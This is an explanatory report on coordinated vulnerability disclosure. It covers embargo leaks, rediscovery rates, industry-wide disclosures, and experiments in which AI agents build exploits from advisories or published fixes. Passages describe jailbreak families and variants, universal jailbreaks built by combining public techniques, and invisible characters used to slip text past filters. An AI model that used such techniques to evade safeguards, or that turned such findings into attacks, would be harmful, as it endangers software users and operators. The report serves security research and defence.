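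These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Nobody has seen most published flaws exploited, so 29 per cent of exploited flaws is a very small share of all published flaws. Some of the others may have been exploited without anyone noticing. In the SecureWorks data, an attack could appear only if a signature existed for the flaw. VulnCheck measures time from publication, so its figures do not show how long a privately reported flaw goes unexploited.

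Even so, the two groups of exploited flaws call for different policies. Early warning is most useful when attackers are already using a flaw, because an embargo then hides it mainly from defenders. If exploitation instead follows within days of publication, operators have little time to install a patch, so it is very important that they have one when the details come out.

Research reported in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* compared the pace of exploitation with the pace of patching over 15 months. Attackers were ahead for about nine of those months and defenders for six. The timing of exploit code could shift the balance. Attackers were still ahead at times whether the code or the patch came out first, because some companies do not or cannot patch in time. A disclosure policy can help operators who install patches promptly, but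 it does much less for those who don't.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) compares the very different answers two teams presented at the 2017 Black Hat security conference.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, obtained data on 207 zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the developer, and their exploits. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group, code-named BUSBY, that acted as a proxy for a nation-state. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile. The news site CyberScoop gives the share as 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent after 14 years. On average, a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years.

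Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead counted duplicates among flaws reported in four widely used products.

| Product | Period | Flaws in sample | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 473 | 81 | 17.1% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
| All four | 2009–2016 | 2,649 | 268 | 10.1% |

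They put the overall rate at 10 to 15 per cent, against earlier estimates of 1 to 6 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, defines a collision as a flaw that someone else independently discovers and discloses within a given period. A criminal group or an intelligence agency that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet would not appear in RAND's figures. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about the US government's process for deciding which flaws to reveal, notes that critics of secrecy mostly want to know how often adversaries find a flaw in secret, while RAND measured how often it became public. It adds that RAND's measure may overstate the danger in one respect.

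BUSBY also had good reason to collect flaws that others were likely to miss, whereas many researchers search browsers and phones for flaws in the hope of a bounty. Developers usually repair reported flaws within months, so the duplicates in Herr's sample had much less time to accumulate than BUSBY's collisions. The gap between the underlying rates is therefore probably larger than the gap between 5.7 and 10.1 per cent.

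The duplicate counts are a better guide to how long a finder can wait if many people are searching the product, and RAND's figure is better if few are. RAND's 90-day figure implies a daily rediscovery risk of about 0.0001, a fifth of the rate in the slow case of the earlier embargo table. At that rate, rediscovery would be unlikely during a 90-day embargo, and leaks would be the main danger.

Both samples end in 2016, before anyone searched for flaws with large language models. Two people who run the same model over the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws, so their discoveries are less independent than two people's separate work usually is. Rediscovery rates measured among human searchers are therefore probably too low for code that many people now examine with AI. They are an even less reliable guide to jailbreaks, which users can find by accident without examining any code.

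### One flaw, nineteen suppliers

*Talking Trojan* (2022), by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge, analyses how an industry responded to a single flaw, in a large disclosure that the two ran themselves. They treat it as a natural experiment, since most makers of programming tools had the same problem and heard of it from the same people. This let them compare companies with non-profit organisations, and companies that handled reports themselves with those that had outsourced the work.

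The flaw concerned source code, the text that programmers write. Some invisible characters control the direction in which text is displayed, as in documents that mix English and Arabic. An attacker can place them in a program's comments so that the code a human reviewer sees looks harmless but differs from the code that the compiler translates for the computer. A related trick uses letters that look alike, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н. The technical paper, *Trojan Source*, demonstrated the attack in languages including C, Java, Python and Rust.

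Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and set a 99-day embargo. They eventually contacted 19 suppliers, seven through an outsourced platform, six through the supplier's own web portal, four by encrypted e-mail and two by ordinary e-mail. All 19 acknowledged the report, and nine committed to a patch. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which host code for others, made the hidden characters visible or added warnings. The Rust and GCC compilers added checks, while the Java team replied that code editors should deal with the problem. More patches followed, and *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) credits the disclosure with fixes to dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories.

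The wording of a report affected how suppliers treated it. Several suppliers closed the case at once because the flaw did not resemble a familiar type that was easy to demonstrate. Reports that named the supplier's own products as at risk worked best. Recipients were also more likely to read a report properly if the flaw had an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. However, the affected supplier normally requests the identifier, so it was of little use for a first contact. Reports of AI flaws may well be dismissed in the same way, since a new kind of jailbreak may not fit any category the recipient knows.

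CERT/CC joined on 9 September, 46 days after the first reports. It accepted the case the same day, opened a private discussion board for the suppliers and brought in three more that the finders had missed. Twelve suppliers joined the board. Boucher and Anderson found it a useful and neutral place to reach everyone at once, and thought that CERT/CC's involvement made their reports more credible. Their impressions are well informed but can't be checked against a comparable group without an intermediary, because CERT/CC was available to all the suppliers from the same date. Nobody can say how many of the nine suppliers that patched would have done so anyway.

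Bug bounties complicated the coordination. Eleven suppliers had bounty programmes, and five of them paid an average of about $2,250. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a summary on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, warns of a potentially dangerous conflict between the incentives of commercial bounty programmes and those of platforms that coordinate many developers. Secrecy is a likely source of this conflict. If a company pays on condition that the finder tells nobody else, the finder loses money by alerting the other suppliers or an intermediary.

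The embargo did not hold perfectly. GitHub searched more than a billion code changes made between January and mid-October 2021 for suspicious use of the characters and found 7,444 matches, of which 98.8 per cent were false alarms. The rest included code that used the characters to obscure what it did, which is not necessarily malicious, and two cases in which recipients of the confidential report had tried the attack in public. A separate search of Rust's package library found no sign of exploitation.

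Two slips among 19 suppliers in about 82 days is a rate of about one slip per organisation every 800 days. The earlier embargo table is based on one every 10,000 days. At the higher rate, with slow rediscovery, five organisations would keep a secret for 60 days about two times in three, and 50 organisations only about one time in 50. The table's assumption therefore looks optimistic, although two slips are too few to give a reliable rate and no attacker is known to have noticed either.

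Boucher and Anderson also reported a comparable flaw to four suppliers of large language-processing systems, in which similar invisible or look-alike characters could corrupt a machine translation or get abusive text past a filter. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure* reports that most of the programming-tool teams took action, some after prodding. Of the four language-processing suppliers, only Google had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk on the subject the following year, although Microsoft was later said to be working on a fix.

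The post suggests several reasons for the gap. Data scientists may have a different attitude to security from people who write compilers, large models are slow and expensive to rebuild and test, and the press took less interest in attacks on machine learning. The comparison cannot show how much each reason contributed. The consequences of the flaws also differed, since a bad translation usually matters less than hidden code in critical software.

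Four suppliers is also a very small sample. If ten of the 23 suppliers acted, nine in the larger group and one in the smaller, and chance alone decided which ten, the group of four would include at most one of them about 40 per cent of the time. The contrast is sharper if "most" of the programming-tool teams means many more than nine, but it would still depend on four organisations and on systems that predate today's chatbots. It does suggest that a confidential report and a generous embargo may not be enough to get an AI flaw fixed. Boucher had also published defences against the language-processing attacks, so the suppliers that did nothing had a remedy to try.

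## Experiments on what partial disclosure reveals and how fast AI flaws can be fixed

Staged disclosure reduces harm only if the withheld detail would have helped attackers and developers use the delay to fix the flaw. Researchers can now test both conditions directly. To test the first, they vary how much they tell an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and work through many steps) about a known software flaw and count how often it succeeds. To test the second, they fix a system against a reported attack, then try variants of that attack.

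### With and without a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, used isolated test systems to reproduce 15 publicly known flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 received each flaw's public description and had five attempts to exploit it. The agent exploited 87 per cent of the flaws, while nine other models exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one flaw, or 7 per cent.

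That drop shows how much a published description helped an automated attacker in early 2024. In the 87 per cent condition, the agent received a description without an exploit, roughly what a cautious finder publishes, and usually succeeded anyway, so the result does not show that holding back a proof of concept protects users. The agent could also search the web, where others may have posted exploits, so the test cannot separate the effect of the description itself from the effect of anything the description helped the agent find.

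The gap is probably also larger than it would be for a typical flaw and a better agent. Fang and colleagues left out flaws they could not reproduce, sometimes because the description was too vague, so the remaining descriptions were more useful than average. The agent also planned poorly. Without a description, it identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them, and it typically kept trying one type of attack instead of switching.

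Later experiments compared other amounts of information. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, with descriptions about 24 words long. The agents only had to trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the program, a step short of a working attack. *AgentXploit* (2026) tested 72 flaws in AI agents, so it is the closest of these experiments to the disclosure of AI flaws. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and its agent always saw the code of the fix. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used compiled programs, which contain no readable source code.

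| Experiment | Flaws | Measure | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | Exploited | No description: 7% | Description: 87% |
| Wang and colleagues, *CyberGym* | 1,507 | Triggered | No description: 3.5% | Description: 9% |
| *AgentXploit* | 72 | Exploited | No description: 59% | Description: 88% |
| Pu and colleagues | 100 | Triggered | Fix alone: 39% | Fix and programmer's explanation: 56% |
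| Wijayadi and colleagues | 20 | Exploited | Unfixed program: 10% | Unfixed and fixed programs: 25% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | 50 | Exploited | Both programs: 24% | Both programs and description: 20% |

The flaws, the agents and the definition of success differ from row to row, so the table does not show a single trend. The CyberGym figures, for example, are for GPT-4.1, and the best model in that study triggered 22 per cent of a smaller sample. Still, a description seems to help strong agents less. It raised GPT-4's total from one flaw to 13 in 2024, but it raised the success rate in AgentXploit by only about half. Once OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had both versions of a program, a description made no measurable difference, because the gap between 24 and 20 per cent is only two flaws.

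Kimi K3, an open-weight model, gained slightly more. It triggered 70 per cent of the flaws with descriptions and 64 per cent without them, and it produced its only working exploit with descriptions. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that publication mostly helps people who can apply knowledge but not discover it, although one exploit is weak evidence.

### What advisories and fixes give away

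*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduces CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds a vulnerable program from its entry in the public CVE catalogue and then writes an exploit. Its developers note that public advisories often include exploit steps or a proof of concept. According to *FORGE* (2026), which reviews such systems, CVE-GENIE reproduced 51 per cent of 841 flaws at $2.77 each. Set-up problems, limits on time or money, and other technical errors account for 360 of its roughly 410 failures. Missing detail was therefore probably not the main obstacle, although an agent with too little information may also run out of time.

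Success rates for other systems range from 13 per cent on a set of 40 critical web flaws to 77 per cent on a selection of flaws in JavaScript packages. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025), researchers reproduced 71 of 102 published flaws, including some with no public proof of concept. In *NICE* (2026), a cheap DeepSeek model started with only each flaw's catalogue number but could look up public exploits. It produced 60 acceptable reproductions out of 110, at an average cost of $0.73. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), the three best of 20 agents handled flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed when an attack involved several connected services and a login. They also did poorly when given incomplete information.

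Attackers can also work from the fix itself. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that the fix is often the only technical detail available to the public. Pu and colleagues' agent triggered 56 per cent of the Linux flaws from the published fix, in an average of 19 minutes and for about $4 per flaw.

The agent's success rate fell to 39 per cent without the short message programmers usually attach to explain a change. It triggered 23 flaws only with the message and six only without it. When the researchers repeated the original test, the agent triggered 11 flaws only in the first run and seven only in the second, so the message probably made a difference. A silent fix, of the kind CISA warns against, would therefore slow such an attacker only somewhat.

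In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models could turn fixes into complete exploits. Their most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, built eight exploits from 18 fixes for the Firefox browser. The first took under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had made the fixes visible in its public code a median of 19 days before releasing them to users. The model also built eight exploits from 21 fixes for Windows, for which Microsoft publishes no source code. Each cost about $2,000 and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

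Claude Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's public models in the test, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. An attacker who builds an exploit within an hour may still need longer to break in. The Firefox experiment used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and a real attacker would also have to find and reach victims.

Wijayadi and colleagues' best agent triggered 88 of 100 flaws in compiled programs and exploited 20. Attempts cost $28 on average, or about $140 per successful exploit. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 exploited programs with standard protections, the agent succeeded against only two. In some successful runs, the agent judged the repaired flaw too weak to exploit and found a different one in the old version, so a fix can draw attention to flaws other than the one it repairs.

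Once a fix is public, withholding the technical details may give operators only hours or days of extra time against such agents. Developers whose products share a flaw therefore have more reason to release their fixes on the same date, which an intermediary can arrange, than they did when studying a fix took weeks. None of these experiments involved a hosted chatbot, whose provider can change a filter without giving attackers two versions to compare.

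### Whether a quick repair holds

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its filter to recognise similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this works after only a few examples. They used six families of jailbreak against three models and had another language model generate up to 1,000 variations for each family. The most effective of five defences retrained the filter on these variations. After one example from each family, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Using the generated variations reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

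These results support giving the developer a complete working example in private, because one may be enough to start a repair. But if altered versions worked half the time before the repair, a 15-fold reduction would leave them working about 3 per cent of the time, and an attacker who tried 20 unrelated versions would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

Peng and colleagues also set the altered versions in advance. They warn that real attackers might design new ones to get past the repaired filter, and that rapid repair may not be enough where a single harmful answer could cause great damage. They measured speed by the number of examples a repair needed, not in hours, so the study does not show how long a company would need to notice a jailbreak, test a repair and deploy it.

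The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase would probably be larger on other requests, because the researchers trained and tested the filter on requests from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Repairs inside the model can also have side effects. *PatchBench* (2026) is a benchmark for repairs that change a model's internal activity to suppress a particular jailbreak. It pairs prompts with harmful answers that a specific model gave, so testers can check whether a repair removed the behaviour and whether it damaged the model's answers to similar requests.

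Repairs to ordinary software often fail against variants of the reported attack too. *P2Patch* (2026) tested an AI attacker against software repairs that had passed initial checks. In 41 per cent of 99 runs, the repair blocked the reported attack but the attacker found another way to exploit the same flaw. It succeeded again in 37 per cent of the 41 runs that went on to a second round.

An unrelated benchmark, also called *PatchBench* (2026), measures how well AI agents repair software. The best agent solved 59 per cent of 213 tasks, and a fivefold increase in its budget added only about two percentage points. Some failed repairs stopped the reported crash but not related ones, and others made the program mishandle harmless inputs. Human programmers also write incomplete fixes, and *CyberGym* found 18 of them while testing its agents. An embargo that ends as soon as the reported example stops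 working may therefore end too early.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this for families of jailbreak the developer has already seen.

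However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Fixing each reported jailbreak separately would therefore achieve little, unless one filter could block most of them. Rediscovery also seems likely, because other people can combine the same techniques.

### One flaw in several models

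Peng and colleagues' experiment also gives some evidence that one kind of jailbreak can work on several developers' models, which is the main argument for an intermediary. Before any repair, five of the six families of jailbreak worked on all three models, from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The sixth worked on two of them. Some of the attack programs adjusted their prompts to the model they were attacking, so often the method carried over but the exact text did not. All three models also had the same filter in front of them, which may explain part of the shared weakness.

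Defences may also carry over between models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used up to 51 target models to compare borrowing a defence from the model that behaved most like the target, from one in the same family, or from one chosen at random. If similarity in behaviour proves a reliable guide, an intermediary could use it to decide which developers to warn first and which repairs to recommend.

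### How long a head start can last

Early access to a capable model helps defenders only until attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere, which happens at the latest when open-weight models catch up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

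In security work, the gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) covers defensive work such as writing rules to detect attacks. The best open-weight and closed models differed by at most 0.04 on each measure, where a perfect score is 1. In Wijayadi and colleagues' main test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 triggered 64 per cent of the flaws and exploited none, while the best closed model triggered 88 per cent and exploited 20 per cent.

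*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 flaws, each with a description and an input that triggered it. With two hours per flaw and standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited four. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 12 and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven, so some closed models did little better than GLM-5.1.

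The researchers ran the main ExploitGym and CyberBinGym experiments with the models' safeguards disabled. Someone using a hosted model with its safeguards on would probably do worse, unless they had a working jailbreak. Reporting and fixing jailbreaks therefore also helps preserve defenders' head start in ordinary software security.

A lag of six months to a year would cover a 90-day disclosure window for a single flaw, but would be too short for a developer to rely on withholding a model as permanent protection. For simpler tasks, such as triggering a flaw that a developer has already fixed, the lag may already be gone.

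## Case reports of secrecy agreements in widely used software

When thousands of companies depend on the same flawed software, somebody has to choose which of them hear about the flaw before the public does. Accounts of individual embargoes can show how people make that choice and how their secrets get out, which alert logs and laboratory tests cannot. These accounts are a poor guide to how often embargoes fail, because reporters have little to write about when an embargo holds.

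### Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014. Google repaired its own servers and told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April. Google also warned some infrastructure companies under embargo, and OpenSSL's Mark Cox later said his team did not know which ones. Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many websites, fixed their systems before the public announcement. Amazon Web Services and Yahoo learned of the flaw only when it was announced publicly, and outsiders could read Yahoo users' passwords for some hours.

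The OpenSSL team had planned to release its fix on 9 April. Meanwhile, Codenomicon discovered the same flaw and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which acted as an intermediary. When the second report reached OpenSSL on 7 April, the team published the fix the same day. The Finnish centre followed normal practice, but it apparently did not know about the embargo and so could not coordinate with it. Zakir Durumeric and other researchers later searched stored traffic from a few networks and found no attacks from before the announcement. The first they found came within a day after it.

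Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most computers, led to a much longer embargo. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found them independently. The companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, far beyond Project Zero's usual 90 days. Large cloud companies and the main operating-system developers used the time to prepare fixes. Many smaller cloud companies heard nothing before publication, and afterwards some of them pooled what they could find out. Intel briefed customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, but the US government and CERT/CC, the intermediary with the longest experience of such cases, learned of the flaws from the news.

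The secret leaked through the repair work, because Linux developers work in public and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory. In late December, an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips did not need the change, which hinted at the reason for it. The technology news site The Register reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it the next day, six days earlier than planned. Despite seven months of preparation, Intel's first update made some computers restart unexpectedly. Within three weeks of the disclosure, Intel was asking customers to stop installing it.

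### The PHP flaws of 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one to 2024, when a developer noticed a problem while fixing something that outside auditors had reported. Nobody could show how to exploit the problem. Each proposed repair risked breaking existing software, creating a new weakness or forcing changes on the makers of many add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation later called this delay a "structural failure".

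In 2026, researchers with AI tools turned the suspicion into a working attack. The security firm Calif reported the attack 12 days into an audit of PHP, which it was conducting through an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The two searches were not fully independent, because Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The security company Wiz reported a further method of attack 13 days later, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz with discovering both flaws independently. The rediscovery was much faster than the older studies of software flaws would suggest, although this is only one case.

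| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem separately |
| 24 August | Wiz reports a further method of attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more methods |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The flaws' catalogue numbers appear on a public forum |
| 21 October | PHP releases its fix, a day earlier than planned |
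| 23 October | Another serious PHP flaw becomes public, without a fix |
| 19 November | PHP releases further fixes, including a correction to October's |

Wiz explained that the flaws had stayed hidden for decades because an attack required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that frontier models made this chain much easier to build (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). Attackers would have the same models sooner or later, so the companies involved tried to keep everything secret until patches were ready to release at the moment of disclosure (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*).

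The group that knew about the vulnerability grew over ten weeks. PHP's maintainers wrote the fix, with several people working on it full time and eventually through weekends. Wiz helped measure how many systems were exposed and check the patch. Cloudflare and other security companies prepared filters that could block attacks before they reached a website. Distributors, which package PHP for their own customers, received the patch in advance so they could release it at the same time. OpenAI and its partners also briefed the White House, CISA and foreign governments.

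### How the secret came out

The plan held until 20 October, when someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the post also gave the range of affected versions, the general kind of attack and a release date of 22 October. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that both numbers were real. The poster later apologised and denied knowing about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

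*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) gives the Foundation's account of how two companies with advance knowledge made matters worse. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating, and the Foundation believes they helped others write an exploit faster. Early on 21 October, the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix before PHP did, so anyone could study the fix while most operators had no patch. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment, so only the Foundation's version of this incident is public.

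The Foundation could not publish as soon as the numbers leaked because the fix was still being packaged. It brought the release forward by one day, probably to 21 October. Poireault's article gives that as the original date, but the Foundation says the leak happened two days before its target.

Governments and website owners acted before they had the patch. The European Union's emergency response team advised organisations to consider cutting vulnerable applications off from the public internet until they could install it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also issued a warning. Hundreds of websites went offline, including government sites in Europe. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

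InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, and therefore three days before the forum post. The attempt could have come from an earlier leak, an attacker's own discovery, or a test by someone involved in the confidential disclosure. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that large-scale activity began shortly after the release, as the experiments with published fixes suggest it would.

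Most of the evidence suggests that this activity did little damage, at least in the first weeks. In late October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on honeypots but no breaches of real organisations, and he found that none of the public exploits worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that a wave of mass hacking had been "largely averted". A headline by Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with those reports. Sanabria attributed the outcome partly to luck, because the flaws are very hard to exploit. He also warned that criminals may have unpublished exploits that work.

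### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew on the PHP case to create a general procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once, where distributors and service providers need time to prepare. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already covered how the company reports flaws in other people's software, including those its AI agents find. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the new procedure's five stages.

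| Stage | Who joins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | They confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix |
| 2 | Selected distributors, hosting companies and security companies | They adapt the fix to older versions, test workarounds and write filters |
| 3 | Governments | Responders brief them |
| 4 | More distributors, providers and operators | They prepare, once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled |
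| 5 | The public | Operators install the patch, and responders publish guidance and keep helping |

Who gets early notice depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs to act, and its ability to handle sensitive information. The same criteria apply to comparable organisations, and the maintainers make the final choice. Each participant receives only what its job requires. One company may need a list of the traces an attack leaves in network logs, while another may need a working exploit.

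Under these rules, a hosting company left out of an embargo like the one on Meltdown could at least ask why a larger rival had been included. But only the maintainers can enforce the rules, and a small team has little time to compare applicants during an emergency. The third criterion is also hard to judge in advance, since PHP's distributors presumably seemed trustworthy when they received the patch.

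Participants would reconsider the date in any of four situations:

- someone exploits the flaw in a real attack
- details leak
- a public patch reveals the flaw
- repairs stall, and the delay increases the risk to users

PHP's developers had set similar conditions, reserving the right to release early if details became public or they saw evidence of attacks. Amazon's record of 17 October would have met the condition about attacks if someone had recognised the attempt at the time and told the maintainers. A company that finds such evidence only by searching its logs afterwards finds it too late to prompt an early release. The procedure would be stronger if those given early notice had to look for attacks and report them.

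Stage 1 includes asking frontier models to find ways around the new fix. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's first fix, from October, was incomplete and that the November release corrected it. If the October fix went through such a test, the test missed something, as in the experiments where repairs passed their initial checks but failed against a second attempt.

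OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators for help with several unresolved questions, including how long the secrecy should last, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates. It also asked whether a government or company that has lost administrative access to its own system should be allowed to break in through the flaw to patch it.

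### What early notice achieved and what it cost

Websites that were slow to patch benefited most clearly in the PHP case. Cloudflare switched on its filters at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, hours before the release, which protected customers who had done nothing. Many owners of PHP servers were unlikely to act quickly. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 per cent, ran versions that no longer receive updates, and fewer than 2 per cent ran the latest release available before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

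A filter operated by another company may be the only protection such systems ever have, and that company can prepare the filter only if someone shares the details early. This part of the PHP response would also apply to hosted AI models, but not to open-weight models that people run themselves.

All three embargoes described so far ended before the planned date.

| Case | Developer told | Planned release | Actual release | Days of secrecy |
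|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 1 April 2014 | 9 April | 7 April | 6 |
| Meltdown and Spectre | 1 June 2017 | 9 January 2018 | 3 January | 216 |
| PHP | 11 August 2026 | 22 October | 21 October | 71 |

In the two longer embargoes, the secret came out in the last days or weeks. Disclosure is more likely by then because more people know the secret and have begun work that outsiders can see, such as changing public code or scheduling an urgent update. The calculation that assumes every organisation leaks at the same constant rate does not account for this. An embargo may be fairly safe while a handful of people write the fix, then become fragile once distributors and operators join.

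The fix should therefore be ready for release before the last group is told about the vulnerability. If PHP's developers had finished packaging their fix before the leak, they could have published it within hours, and Chainguard's early release would have mattered less. Preparing in this order would take longer, because distributors would start their own work later. But a leak would then cut preparations short without leaving every user unprotected.

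The ten weeks of secrecy also put users at risk, because anyone else who found the flaws could have used them against websites whose owners had no reason to be on guard. Little of this delay was due to early notice itself, since the fix was difficult and the developers could not have released it in August. The published dates do not show how much time the wider preparations added.

Taking websites offline was expensive too, and Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The absence of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, because filters, shutdowns and quick patching may have prevented them, or the flaws may have been too difficult to exploit on a large scale. Owners who acted on 20 and 21 October could not have known that the public exploits would fail, so their decision was more reasonable than it may look in hindsight.

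### When the fix gives the flaw away

In open-source projects, secrecy often ends when a developer adds the fix to the public code, regardless of the agreed date. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist and open-source developer, described an extreme example involving cohttp, a library that programs written in the OCaml language use to communicate over the web. Probing for the flaw began about ten minutes after the fix became public. Even operators who receive updates automatically may not have the new version by then.

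Ten minutes is roughly in line with the speed at which agents worked from published fixes in the experiments. However, it describes probing rather than a break-in, and one library with a modest number of users does not establish a general rate. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's conclusion that AI agents can turn small public clues into working exploits, so embargoes protect open-source projects less than they used to, and the projects need to patch and release faster.

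The Linux changes for Meltdown were publicly visible for weeks before outsiders worked out their purpose. A team that did the same now would probably have much less time before outsiders understood the changes. It is safer to develop the fix in private and publish the code, the finished update and the advisory together. This is harder for volunteers, whose usual tools for testing and reviewing code are public. It also excludes outside reviewers who might notice a mistake in the fix.

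### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic, whose models had become good at finding flaws in other people's software, had been giving developers 90 days before publication. On 16 November, nearly four weeks after the PHP release, it announced that it would give them much less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the new periods, which apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

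| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure window, critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Disclosure window, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait after a patch before giving full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Unanswered first report goes to an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Disclosure window when attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

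If a developer releases a patch for a critical flaw on the last day of the window, the full details will now come out 60 days after the report, rather than 135 days under the old policy. The 45 days for less serious flaws happen to match the period CERT/CC chose in 2000.

Anthropic argues that the old period rested on two outdated assumptions: that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. It says that models can now help write fixes, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve but publishes no rate. The PHP case supports this trend, but without a rate nobody can check whether 30 days is a better choice than 20 or 60.

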